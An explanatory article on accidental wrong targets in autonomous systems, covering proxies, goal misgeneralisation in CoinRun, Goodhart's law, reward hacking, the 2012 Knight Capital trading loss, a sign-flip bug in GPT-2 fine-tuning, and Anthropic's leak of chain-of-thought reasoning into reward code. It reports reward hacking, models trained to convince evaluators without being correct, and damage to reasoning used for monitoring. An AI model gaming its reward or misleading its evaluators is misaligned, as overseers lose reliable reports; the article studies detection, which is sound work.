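# Accidental wrong targets in autonomous systems: how they arise and how they are found

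## What a wrong target is and where it comes from

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person approving each step. Examples include trading programs, driverless taxis, the software that orders posts in a social media feed, and language models that write and run code. The intended goal is what the people who build or own the system want it to achieve. The target is what they actually build, train or instruct it to achieve. When the two differ by accident, a system can work exactly as built and still produce a result that nobody wanted. Sabotage and deliberate misuse are a separate subject because someone wants the harmful result.

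*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a designer who wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but who rewards a household robot for keeping visible clutter low. The robot may then push things under tables or into the wrong cupboards. The intended goal is a tidy house, and the target is low visible clutter. Visible clutter is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. A camera can count the objects on a floor, but it can't measure whether the owner will be able to find things.

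Proxies are hard to avoid. A health-care company may use cost in place of health need, and a software team may use a set of tests in place of working code. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) argue that the way learning systems are usually designed forces designers to use proxies, because they have to write the goal as a mathematical function and can rarely fit their whole intention into it. They also observe that machine learning has done best where a good-enough proxy is easy to find, as in image sorting, where the proxy is to make as few mistakes as possible on a given set of pictures.

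Many learning systems train on examples that each come with a recorded answer, called the label. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels, so whatever the label records becomes the target. Amazon once developed a tool that rated job applicants' CVs from one to five stars. According to Rudner and Toner, it was trained on the CVs of people the company had already hired. The label therefore meant "somebody Amazon hired", but the goal was to find strong candidates. After several months, the engineers discovered that the tool gave lower ratings to CVs with wording such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice.

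In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores instead of recorded answers. It tries actions and comes to favour those that score well. A robot learning to put away a mug might gain points as the mug gets closer to the sink and lose points for breaking it. Each source of scores is called a reward signal, and engineers often combine several, each with its own weight. Some goals, such as a good summary of a text, cannot be written as a formula, so people judge or compare the system's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and supplies the scores. Today's large language models get both kinds of training. They first learn from enormous amounts of internet text, then gain skills such as mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning.

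### Where errors enter

Rudner and Toner separate three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which here means that the mug arrives in time and nothing breaks. The design specification is the formula in the software, which might encourage distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot does in the real world. These levels correspond to the intended goal, the target and the behaviour, and an error can arise at any point from the goal to the behaviour.

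Suppose the robot breaks mugs. The designer may have chosen a poor measure, such as distance from other objects, which has no bearing on how hard the gripper squeezes. The training data may be wrong, for example because the people who labelled the pictures marked cracked mugs as whole. The formula may be correct but coded wrongly, with a plus sign in place of a minus that turns the penalty for breakage into a bonus. The terms may all be correct but badly weighted, so that saving ten seconds counts for more than avoiding a broken mug. Even with a sound target, the robot can misread the situation during use. For example, its software may classify a glass shelf as empty space, so the arm makes a movement that would be correct if the shelf were not there.

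In the least obvious case, the robot learns a wrong target even though the reward is correct on every training example. If every training kitchen had its cupboard to the left of the sink, going left of the sink earned the same reward as going to the cupboard.

These points can overlap. Amazon's label, for example, was both a data problem and a badly chosen measure. Distinguishing them is still useful because different checks catch different errors. A second programmer who reads the code can find a flipped sign, but will not notice that the correctly coded quantity was the wrong one to measure.

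### Written down wrongly or learned wrongly

Misspecification occurs when the target as written down differs from the intended goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a wrong target even though the reward was right on every training example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both among the ways a model can come to pursue goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

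*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. An agent (the learning program that controls the character) starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

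The reward contained no mistake, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical scores in the training levels, so training could not distinguish them, and going right was apparently easier to learn. "Go right" is itself an interpretation, since the agent might instead have learned to reach the end wall. To test this, the team made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

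The ambiguity is clearer in another of their experiments, in which they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the designers meant "yellow" or "line", and nothing in the training mazes distinguished the two.

More varied training helps, though sometimes it takes a lot of variation. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a maze where the prize was a piece of cheese, the researchers scattered the cheese over a growing region around the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. One plausible explanation is that a few examples that clearly contradict the wrong target help more than many that only make it a less precise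 guide, but the experiments did not test this directly.

Having a wrong target is different from simply failing. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term "goal misgeneralization" only for systems that can still do the intended task but competently do something else. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they paired it with a partner that took the wrong order, it followed that partner too, and collected repeated penalties. It got stuck when they turned its view upside down, which they count as an ordinary failure.

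The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer prompts the user for the missing values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied with a question about the value of 6, because it had learned to produce at least one question before answering.

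Misspecification and misgeneralisation need different fixes. Designers have to change a misspecified target, because the system scores well on its reward while doing the wrong thing. A system with a misgeneralised goal, as Langosco and colleagues point out, scores badly on the training reward once circumstances change, so the designers have to change the training examples or the learning method. The two problems are not always easy to tell apart. A designer can choose a proxy that works throughout training and fails only outside it, and the resulting behaviour may look just like misgeneralisation.

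### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

People usually choose a proxy because it has tracked the goal well in the past, but optimising it can break that relationship. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular form of Goodhart's law, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) traces to Strathern in 1997, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes the target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

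- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects noise. *Embedded Agency* has the example of a basketball team that picks its players on height alone.
- Extremal: at extreme values the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, and its readings then stop matching the damage.
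- Causal: somebody acts on the proxy in a way that does not move the goal. Informative answers from a language model may tend to be both long and good, but, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: other people or agents exploit the proxy for goals of their own. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

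Regressional error is mild but, according to Manheim and Garrabrant, unavoidable with any inexact measure. If the goal and the noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an option that scores 10 points above average on the proxy will on average be only 5 points above average on the goal, which is still good but less good than it looks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising the proxy more heavily depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large. Where such gaps are comparatively common, heavier optimisation can harm the goal.

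*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) turns this worry into a definition. It compares a proxy with the true reward, the score that would capture the intended goal exactly. The proxy is hackable if a change in behaviour can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The paper's example is another cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the robot earns points only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Switching from those two rooms to the attic therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. If the robot earns points for both the attic and the bedroom, no change in behaviour can do this, even though the proxy still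 omits the kitchen.

A small change in what the owner values can make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives one point for every room is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy fails because it gives the attic and bedroom together 2 points and the kitchen only 1, while the owner values the pair at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3.

Skalse and colleagues then allow the system to choose among actions with any probabilities. The only unhackable pairs left are those in which one reward is constant or both rank every possible behaviour identically. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive. The criticism has some merit, because the definition counts nearly every proxy that anyone would use as hackable and doesn't address how likely the harm is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*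 (2025) sets out a newer definition, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the reference behaviour did. For a household robot, the reference might be the way it tidied before the latest round of training.

The newer definition is closer to what engineers usually mean by reward hacking, which is scoring well through a flaw in the reward or test instead of doing the task. In a much-cited case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the track. The harm can also appear late in training. Skalse and colleagues describe runs in which proxy and true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed as the proxy kept rising.

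### Why the usual scores miss it

A developer who watched only the proxy in such a run would see steady improvement. Most everyday performance figures, such as accuracy against the labels, average reward or the rise in a chosen metric, have this weakness because developers compute them from the target. They measure how well the system hits its target, but not whether the target is right. If Amazon's engineers had held back some CVs and compared the tool's ratings with the company's past decisions, the tool would have scored better the more closely it copied Amazon's habits, including its treatment of women. An A/B test, which gives two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results, has the same weakness if the result it measures is the proxy. Rudner and Toner worry most about errors of this kind, which stay hidden in testing and may surface only over long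 periods or at large scale.

An independent measure, meaning evidence about the intended goal that nobody used to set or train the target, can expose a wrong target. The robot's designer could, for example, ask owners whether they can find their belongings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Seeing this required a separate check of the answers, because the evaluators' verdicts alone would have suggested progress. If developers begin to train on an independent measure, however, it becomes part of the target, and Goodhart's law applies to it too.

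Misgeneralised goals need a somewhat different check. The reward in CoinRun was right, so the score could expose the fault, but only in levels where the coin was not at the right-hand edge. The agent would have looked competent in any number of new levels with the coin at the end. Even in suitable levels, the score alone can mislead, because an agent can get the coin without aiming for it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment to test their own proprietary remedy, and their ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. When the researchers looked at the trained agent's behaviour, they found it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

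*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds a second score for the suspected wrong goal. In a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner during training, the evaluation also gives a point for reaching the corner, a reward that was not used in training. A low cheese score and a high corner score indicate that the agent has kept its skills but is heading for the wrong place. This method only works if somebody has already thought of the wrong goal.

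## Retired trading code switched back on at Knight Capital in 2012

A system that doesn't learn can also end up with a target nobody chose. On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. Within about 45 minutes it had built up positions that cost the firm more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explained the cause in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, but the order is much more precise than the press reports of August 2012, which relied on guesses and unnamed sources.

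### How the router lost its stopping point

The software was an order router called SMARS. It received a customer's order, called the parent order, and sent one or more smaller child orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were on offer there.

SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded through its child orders and stopped the function when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code, so Power Peg no longer stopped when the parent order was full. Knight did not retest it after the move. The fault did no harm for seven years because nobody was using the function.

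In the summer of 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The programmers meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which function the software runs. A "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code, but it still started Power Peg on servers with the old code. Reusing the flag was safe only if the old code was gone from every server.

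Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the code to one of them. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. If the new function had used its own flag, the old code would probably have stayed inactive and the missed server would have caused only minor trouble.

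In an invented example, a customer orders 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. With a working counter, the router stops after ten child orders. On the eighth server, where the counter did not work, the router would keep sending child orders after the tenth. At seven purchases a second, the customer's order would be full in under two seconds, and Knight would own about 42,000 shares after a minute and 1.9 million after 45 minutes.

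Those invented numbers are close to the real averages. The eighth server and, later, others processed 212 small customer orders through Power Peg. The router sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That averages about 1.9 million shares per customer order, with roughly 100 shares in each execution.

By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks. In another 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought, so it owed shares it would have to buy back. Its own trading had also moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at $3.50 the night before and shot above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

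The exchange undid some trades in only six companies' stocks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*, so Knight could not simply return the shares. Knight first put the loss at $440 million. By October the figure had risen to $461.1 million, Wagner reported.

### Warnings and a repair that made things worse

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, as SMARS processed orders for pre-market trading. These orders were separate from the 212 that later caused the damage. Before 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had retired the Power Peg function nine years earlier, so the message was an almost direct clue to the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff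 generally did not read them when they came in. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the cause.

Once trading started, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the exchange contacted Knight within minutes. By the third minute, trading in all stocks on the exchange was running at more than double the previous week's average, and it peaked at 9:58. Traders at other firms couldn't understand why nobody had used an off switch.

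The staff could see that something was wrong but did not know what to do about it. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly trace the new ones. The monitoring screen did not show each account's limits, and it ran late and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. According to unnamed sources in Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*, staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause. The same sources said the old system multiplied trades by a thousand. The SEC described a function that did not stop and mentioned no multiplier.

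Knight's technology team tried to fix the router while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders still carried the reused flag and now activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to many software faults, but the earlier version of this software had been safe only while nobody set that flag to "yes".

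### The controls the SEC found lacking

Knight had checks against mistaken orders, but most were in the systems that handled an order before it reached SMARS. The 212 customer orders were valid, so they passed those checks. One price limit also applied to child orders, but it exempted orders that customers had sent before the opening for the opening auction, including these 212. Even without that exemption, it would have let through any order priced within 9.5% of the market.

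The SEC found that Knight needed a check at the router's exit, such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. In the invented example, an order for 1,000 shares goes in, and the eleventh purchase brings the total bought to 1,100. A real router may resend a child order that finds no seller, so counting shares bought is more reliable than counting orders sent. Another part of Knight's order system had already detected that the customers' orders were full, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

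This comparison works as an independent measure because the customer's order specifies the intended goal exactly and Power Peg has no influence on the order. The person running the check does not need to know that Power Peg exists. Few of the systems in later cases have such a measure, because goals like "health need" or "a worthwhile feed" cannot be specified as exactly as a stock order.

Knight also lacked automatic limits on the firm's overall trading. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop trading. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of more than $2 million a second that morning, so a working link would have halted the router very early. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a set profit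 or loss limit. For the firm as a whole, it relied on people watching a screen that raised no alarms.

The SMARS team also had no written procedure for installing code, although other groups at Knight did, and no rule for retesting old code after changing it. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC judged that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event, as could a procedure that included the 97 emails in normal monitoring. A retest in 2005 could have found the disconnected counter.

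The year before, Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that it complied with an SEC rule, in force since July 2011, that required brokers to guard against erroneous and duplicate orders. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Scoring a system against its own target has the same weakness, because a control can work as intended and still be in the wrong place.

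Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise after the market opened on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million, a small sum compared with its loss, and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. Knight had needed $400 million from investors to stay in business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*. It merged with a competitor, GETCO, in 2013.

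Later European rules, which Britain has kept, address several of the same gaps. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to set limits on the number and value of orders before they deploy an algorithm, and to have a designated person review any material change to the live system. The rule closest to Knight's case requires software that disables a trading system after a fixed number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, though this alone would not have saved Knight, because its losses came from orders that had already been executed.

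Automatic limits work without anyone diagnosing the fault, but a system that trades wrongly and slowly can stay below every limit. Comparing the system's outputs with its inputs would catch that slower error, provided the inputs are right.

### Wrong target or malfunction?

There is a strong case that Knight's router malfunctioned rather than had a wrong target. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, blamed an "undetected bug". Nobody decided that the router should trade without end. Power Peg's programmers gave the code a stopping point, which a later change accidentally disconnected. A worn washer can keep a tap running without making that the tap's purpose. Some philosophers hold that the designers' intentions determine what an artefact is for, one of several competing views listed in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). On that view, the router's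 purpose was still to fill customers' orders, and it failed to do so.

The code on the eighth server ran as written. The server placed valid orders without crashing, and trading venues executed millions of them. But its instructions now described a different outcome. "Buy 1,000 shares" combines an activity with a stopping point, and without that point it becomes an instruction to buy shares indefinitely. WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?*, written before the cause was public, quotes a software executive, George Michaels, who guessed that the program had failed to register its completed trades. He compared it to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps emptying buckets of water until the place floods because nobody has told it when to stop.

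Defining "working" does not settle whether Knight's router was broken or was a sound machine with the wrong instructions. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) considers three definitions: fitness for the intended use, agreement with the seller's claims, and agreement with what the people affected expect. It finds the first two incomplete and the third too broad, and classifies kinds of failure instead. Knight's router plainly failed its intended use, but either kind of machine would have failed it.

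If a target is whatever people actually build a system to achieve, intended or not, then the eighth server had a wrong target, but only in a limited sense. Power Peg had no score to raise and could not improve, whereas a learning system with a code error in its reward can get better at the wrong task during training. Someone looking for a malfunction would have retested Power Peg in 2005, after Knight moved the counter, while someone looking for a wrong target would have compared the router's trades with its customers' orders. The second check could have allowed Knight to stop the router that morning without knowing which piece of code was at fault.

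## Code errors in the reward used to train language models

A coding error like Knight's can also occur in the reward used to train a learning system. This happened at OpenAI in 2019, while it was training GPT-2, a language model that is small by today's standards.

### Reward and penalty in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Hired raters read four continuations at a time and picked the happiest. The team used about 5,000 of these choices to train a reward model to score continuations. They scaled the scores so that GPT-2's ordinary text averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a continuation scoring 2 is much happier than usual.

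A reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to what it learned from, and GPT-2 could score higher by leaving that range. In one trial, the team used an automatic mood classifier in place of the raters and put no restraint on the model. It wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". For the main experiments the team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

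R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the opening passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The original model would write that continuation with probability ρ(y|x), and the model in training writes it with probability π(y|x). If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is 0 and there is no penalty. If training has made the continuation 100 times as likely, the logarithm is about 4.6. The average of this logarithm over everything the trained model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the whole term is called the KL penalty. The number β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence.

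For the happy continuations, the team adjusted β during training to hold the drift near 10 units. Over a continuation of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), this drift makes each token typically about one and a half times as likely as before. Even with this mild change per token, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time. In one sample, a constable at a police station stands up and smiles, pleased to see his visitors.

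The penalty was also part of the task, because the raters judged mood and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The target therefore had two parts, each with its own sign in the code.

### One bug and two signs

An invented example shows what happens when either sign is wrong. In it, β is 0.1, and fluent text drifts by 10 units and gibberish by 100, so their penalties are 1 point and 10 points. Cheerful text gets a reward of 2 if fluent and 3 if gibberish, while offensive text gets −2 if fluent and −3 if gibberish.

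| Formula in the code | Fluent and cheerful | Fluent and offensive | Cheerful gibberish | Offensive gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward − penalty (intended) | 1 | −3 | −7 | −13 |
| −reward − penalty | −3 | 1 | −13 | −7 |
| reward + penalty | 3 | −1 | 13 | 7 |
| −reward + penalty | −1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

Training favours the text with the highest score. The model writes fluently as long as the penalty is subtracted, and the sign of the reward determines whether the text is cheerful or offensive. If the penalty is added instead, gibberish scores highest whatever the sign of the reward.

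This does not depend on the particular numbers. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible behaviour under the intended formula as the original model's probability for each text, ρ, multiplied by e^(r/β). If only the reward changes sign, the multiplier becomes e^(−r/β). The text then shifts towards the lowest rewards but stays close to natural language, because ρ is still in the product. If the penalty is reversed, the total is highest for a model that always writes the same continuation, the one with the largest value of r − β log ρ, which favours text the original model would almost never produce. The automatic adjustment of β would have made things worse. It raised β by up to 2% per update whenever drift exceeded the goal, and with the penalty's sign reversed, a higher β rewards drift more.

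The published account of the bug is hard to reconcile with this. Ziegler and colleagues write that a code change reversed the sign of the reward. They say that this alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but that the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. They report that the model was then optimized for negative sentiment in natural language. Taken literally, their account describes two reversed signs, which would produce gibberish, as in the bottom row of the table. Reversing only the reward would produce the fluent, offensive text they saw.

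"The reward" here most likely means the whole of R, including the penalty. Reversing all of R produces incoherent text, as reported. If the bug then flipped the penalty a second time, it would regain its proper sign and only r would be reversed, which matches the result. This is a reconstruction, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) doesn't settle the matter because it repeats the account in nearly the same words. But a model rewarded for drift could hardly have kept writing natural language.

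The formula that Ziegler and colleagues print for training the reward model also has a sign error. It is labelled "loss", meaning a quantity that training minimises, but it lacks a minus sign. Minimising it as printed would train the reward model to give the raters' favourite the lowest score. The error is presumably only in the write-up, because the main experiments worked.

Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. The reward model therefore learned to give such text its lowest scores. After the flip, those scores became the highest rewards, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

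The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished. A graph of the score might not have alerted them, because if the code recorded the reversed total, the curve would have climbed just as it does in a successful run.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposes a safeguard modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any rater stop the training. Raters are well suited to this because they know what the text should be like and don't need to understand the code. But they need to see what the model is currently writing. In some of the paper's experiments, raters judged only text from the original model, so they would have had no reason to stop the training. A simpler precaution is to score one cheerful and one offensive passage with the finished reward code before training and check that the cheerful one scores higher.

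### Written reasoning in Anthropic's reward inputs

Anyone who reads a page of the faulty GPT-2's output can see the problem, but an error at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was much harder to spot. Current language models often write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic intends its reward code to ignore this text and score only the rest. Developers use the reasoning as evidence of how a model arrived at an answer. This evidence is weaker if the model has earned points for how its reasoning looks, because the reasoning is then part of the target and no longer an independent measure.

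In April 2026 the company disclosed that this separation had failed for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable for general release and gave only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error let the reward code receive the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The faulty environments (task set-ups with their own reward code) covered operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

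Suppose two attempts produce identical, correct spreadsheets, but the reasoning sounds careful in one and careless in the other. The attempts should get the same score. If the grader is a language model that sees the reasoning, it may give the careful-sounding attempt more points, and training will then favour careful-sounding reasoning whether or not it improves the spreadsheet. Anthropic confirms that the reasoning reached preference models, a kind of reward model, in some cases. A simple program that checks one cell of the spreadsheet would score both attempts equally even if its input included the reasoning. The 8% therefore measures how often the reward code received the reasoning, and the share of episodes in which this changed the score could be much smaller.

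In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, though it thought some effect was plausible. It judged that this and other process errors posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but conceded that they reflected a "standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Anthropic was already reviewing environments before training for rewards that a model could exploit and for instructions that did not match the reward, and it fixed numerous problems this way. It also monitored episodes during training for bad behaviour. These checks covered the task and the model's actions, but the fault was in which text reached the grader. Neither check would have found it when a model worked honestly.

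Anthropic later found more sources of exposure, and admits that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes new estimates from the company's August 2026 report: 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These are lower bounds. thezvi concludes that the problem was worse than people had thought. More models were affected, but the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 8%, perhaps because the two estimates count different things. Anthropic also takes a more serious view of the consequences than before. By thezvi's account, it now believes that the exposure substantially damaged the usefulness of Mythos Preview's reasoning for monitoring, although it sees no sign that the reasoning has become less faithful.

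The August report also describes a bug closer to the GPT-2 case, though it affected training on examples instead of a reward. Anthropic had prepared conversations in which the model misbehaves and then owns up, intending to train it only on the owning up. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, the bug gave every one of the model's turns a weight of 1, so the model learned the misbehaviour as well. At that stage it went along with harmful behaviour already written into its side of a conversation about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable point. Anthropic fixed the bug and, for the final Fable 5 and Mythos 5, restarted training from before the faulty data. An error like this shows up in ordinary tests of behaviour, so it is easier to catch than a leak into the grader's input.

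### Redwood's criticism and two ways to find the leak

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, criticises the company mainly for letting accidental training against the chain of thought (CoT) happen again. A separate bug had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process as soon as it found that bug. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, was also exposed, but Redwood attributes this to unclear priorities at the company.

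Redwood Research qualifies its criticism by noting that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on reading the models' reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. Redwood also does not consider these incidents typical of the company's safety work. One contributor guesses that the accidents are not the main reason Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. But Redwood worries that the same carelessness would do far more harm with a more dangerous model, when developers may depend on such measurements to decide whether to continue.

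Redwood speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking every environment for this mistake. It proposes two checks that work without knowing which group made the error.

The simpler check is to read a random sample of exactly what the reward code or reward model receives. Redwood suggests 100 samples. If a share p of episodes is faulty, the chance that at least one of the 100 is faulty is 1 − (1 − p)^100. At a rate of 8%, that chance is about 99.98%, and the reader would find eight faulty cases on average. At 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%.

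The table extends the calculation to some of the later estimates. The 0.1% row shows the level that Anthropic's new controls are meant to get below, according to a summary on the investor site Webull.

| Share of episodes affected | Case | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 93.5% | 110 |
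| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August estimate | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | Upper limit for the new controls | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Earlier bug in Opus 4.6 | 1% | about 30,000 |

All of this assumes that the reader recognises a faulty case. Somebody who doesn't know that the reasoning should be missing will see an ordinary transcript, and Redwood Research likewise says that the inspector must know the aim. It also suggests focusing some of the reading on influential parts of training, such as the end, where most cases of the rare Opus 4.6 bug occurred. Sampling by environment would also help, because if an environment leaks in every episode, one sample from it is enough, however small its share of the total.

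The other check needs no human reader, so it can cover far more episodes. The tester takes a finished attempt, changes only the reasoning, and runs the reward code again. The score should stay the same, because the reasoning isn't supposed to affect it. Language-model graders can give slightly different scores to the same input, so the tester has to measure that variation first. If an unchanged attempt repeatedly scores between 0.69 and 0.71, but the score falls to 0.55 with careless-sounding reasoning, the reasoning is almost certainly reaching the grader.

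An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because the grader may have received the reasoning and given the same score anyway. It therefore makes sense to try several changes, such as deleting the reasoning, replacing it with another attempt's, or adding a correct answer to it. Reading the grader's input would reveal the leak even if the score stayed the same. The two checks work well together because people can read a small sample closely while a program tests tens of thousands of episodes for rare cases.

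Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process should have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood is an outside group and can't know how Anthropic's systems fit together, so its second estimate may be too low. Even several times that much work would have been worth doing to keep the models' reasoning from affecting their scores.

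Anthropic did carry out a much broader review. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese trade-press article, reports that the company froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026 and reviewed them and their rewards. It found exploitable rewards, broken tasks, wrong settings or similar problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Faults this common would show up in even a small random sample, though the figure is not a count of reasoning leaks.

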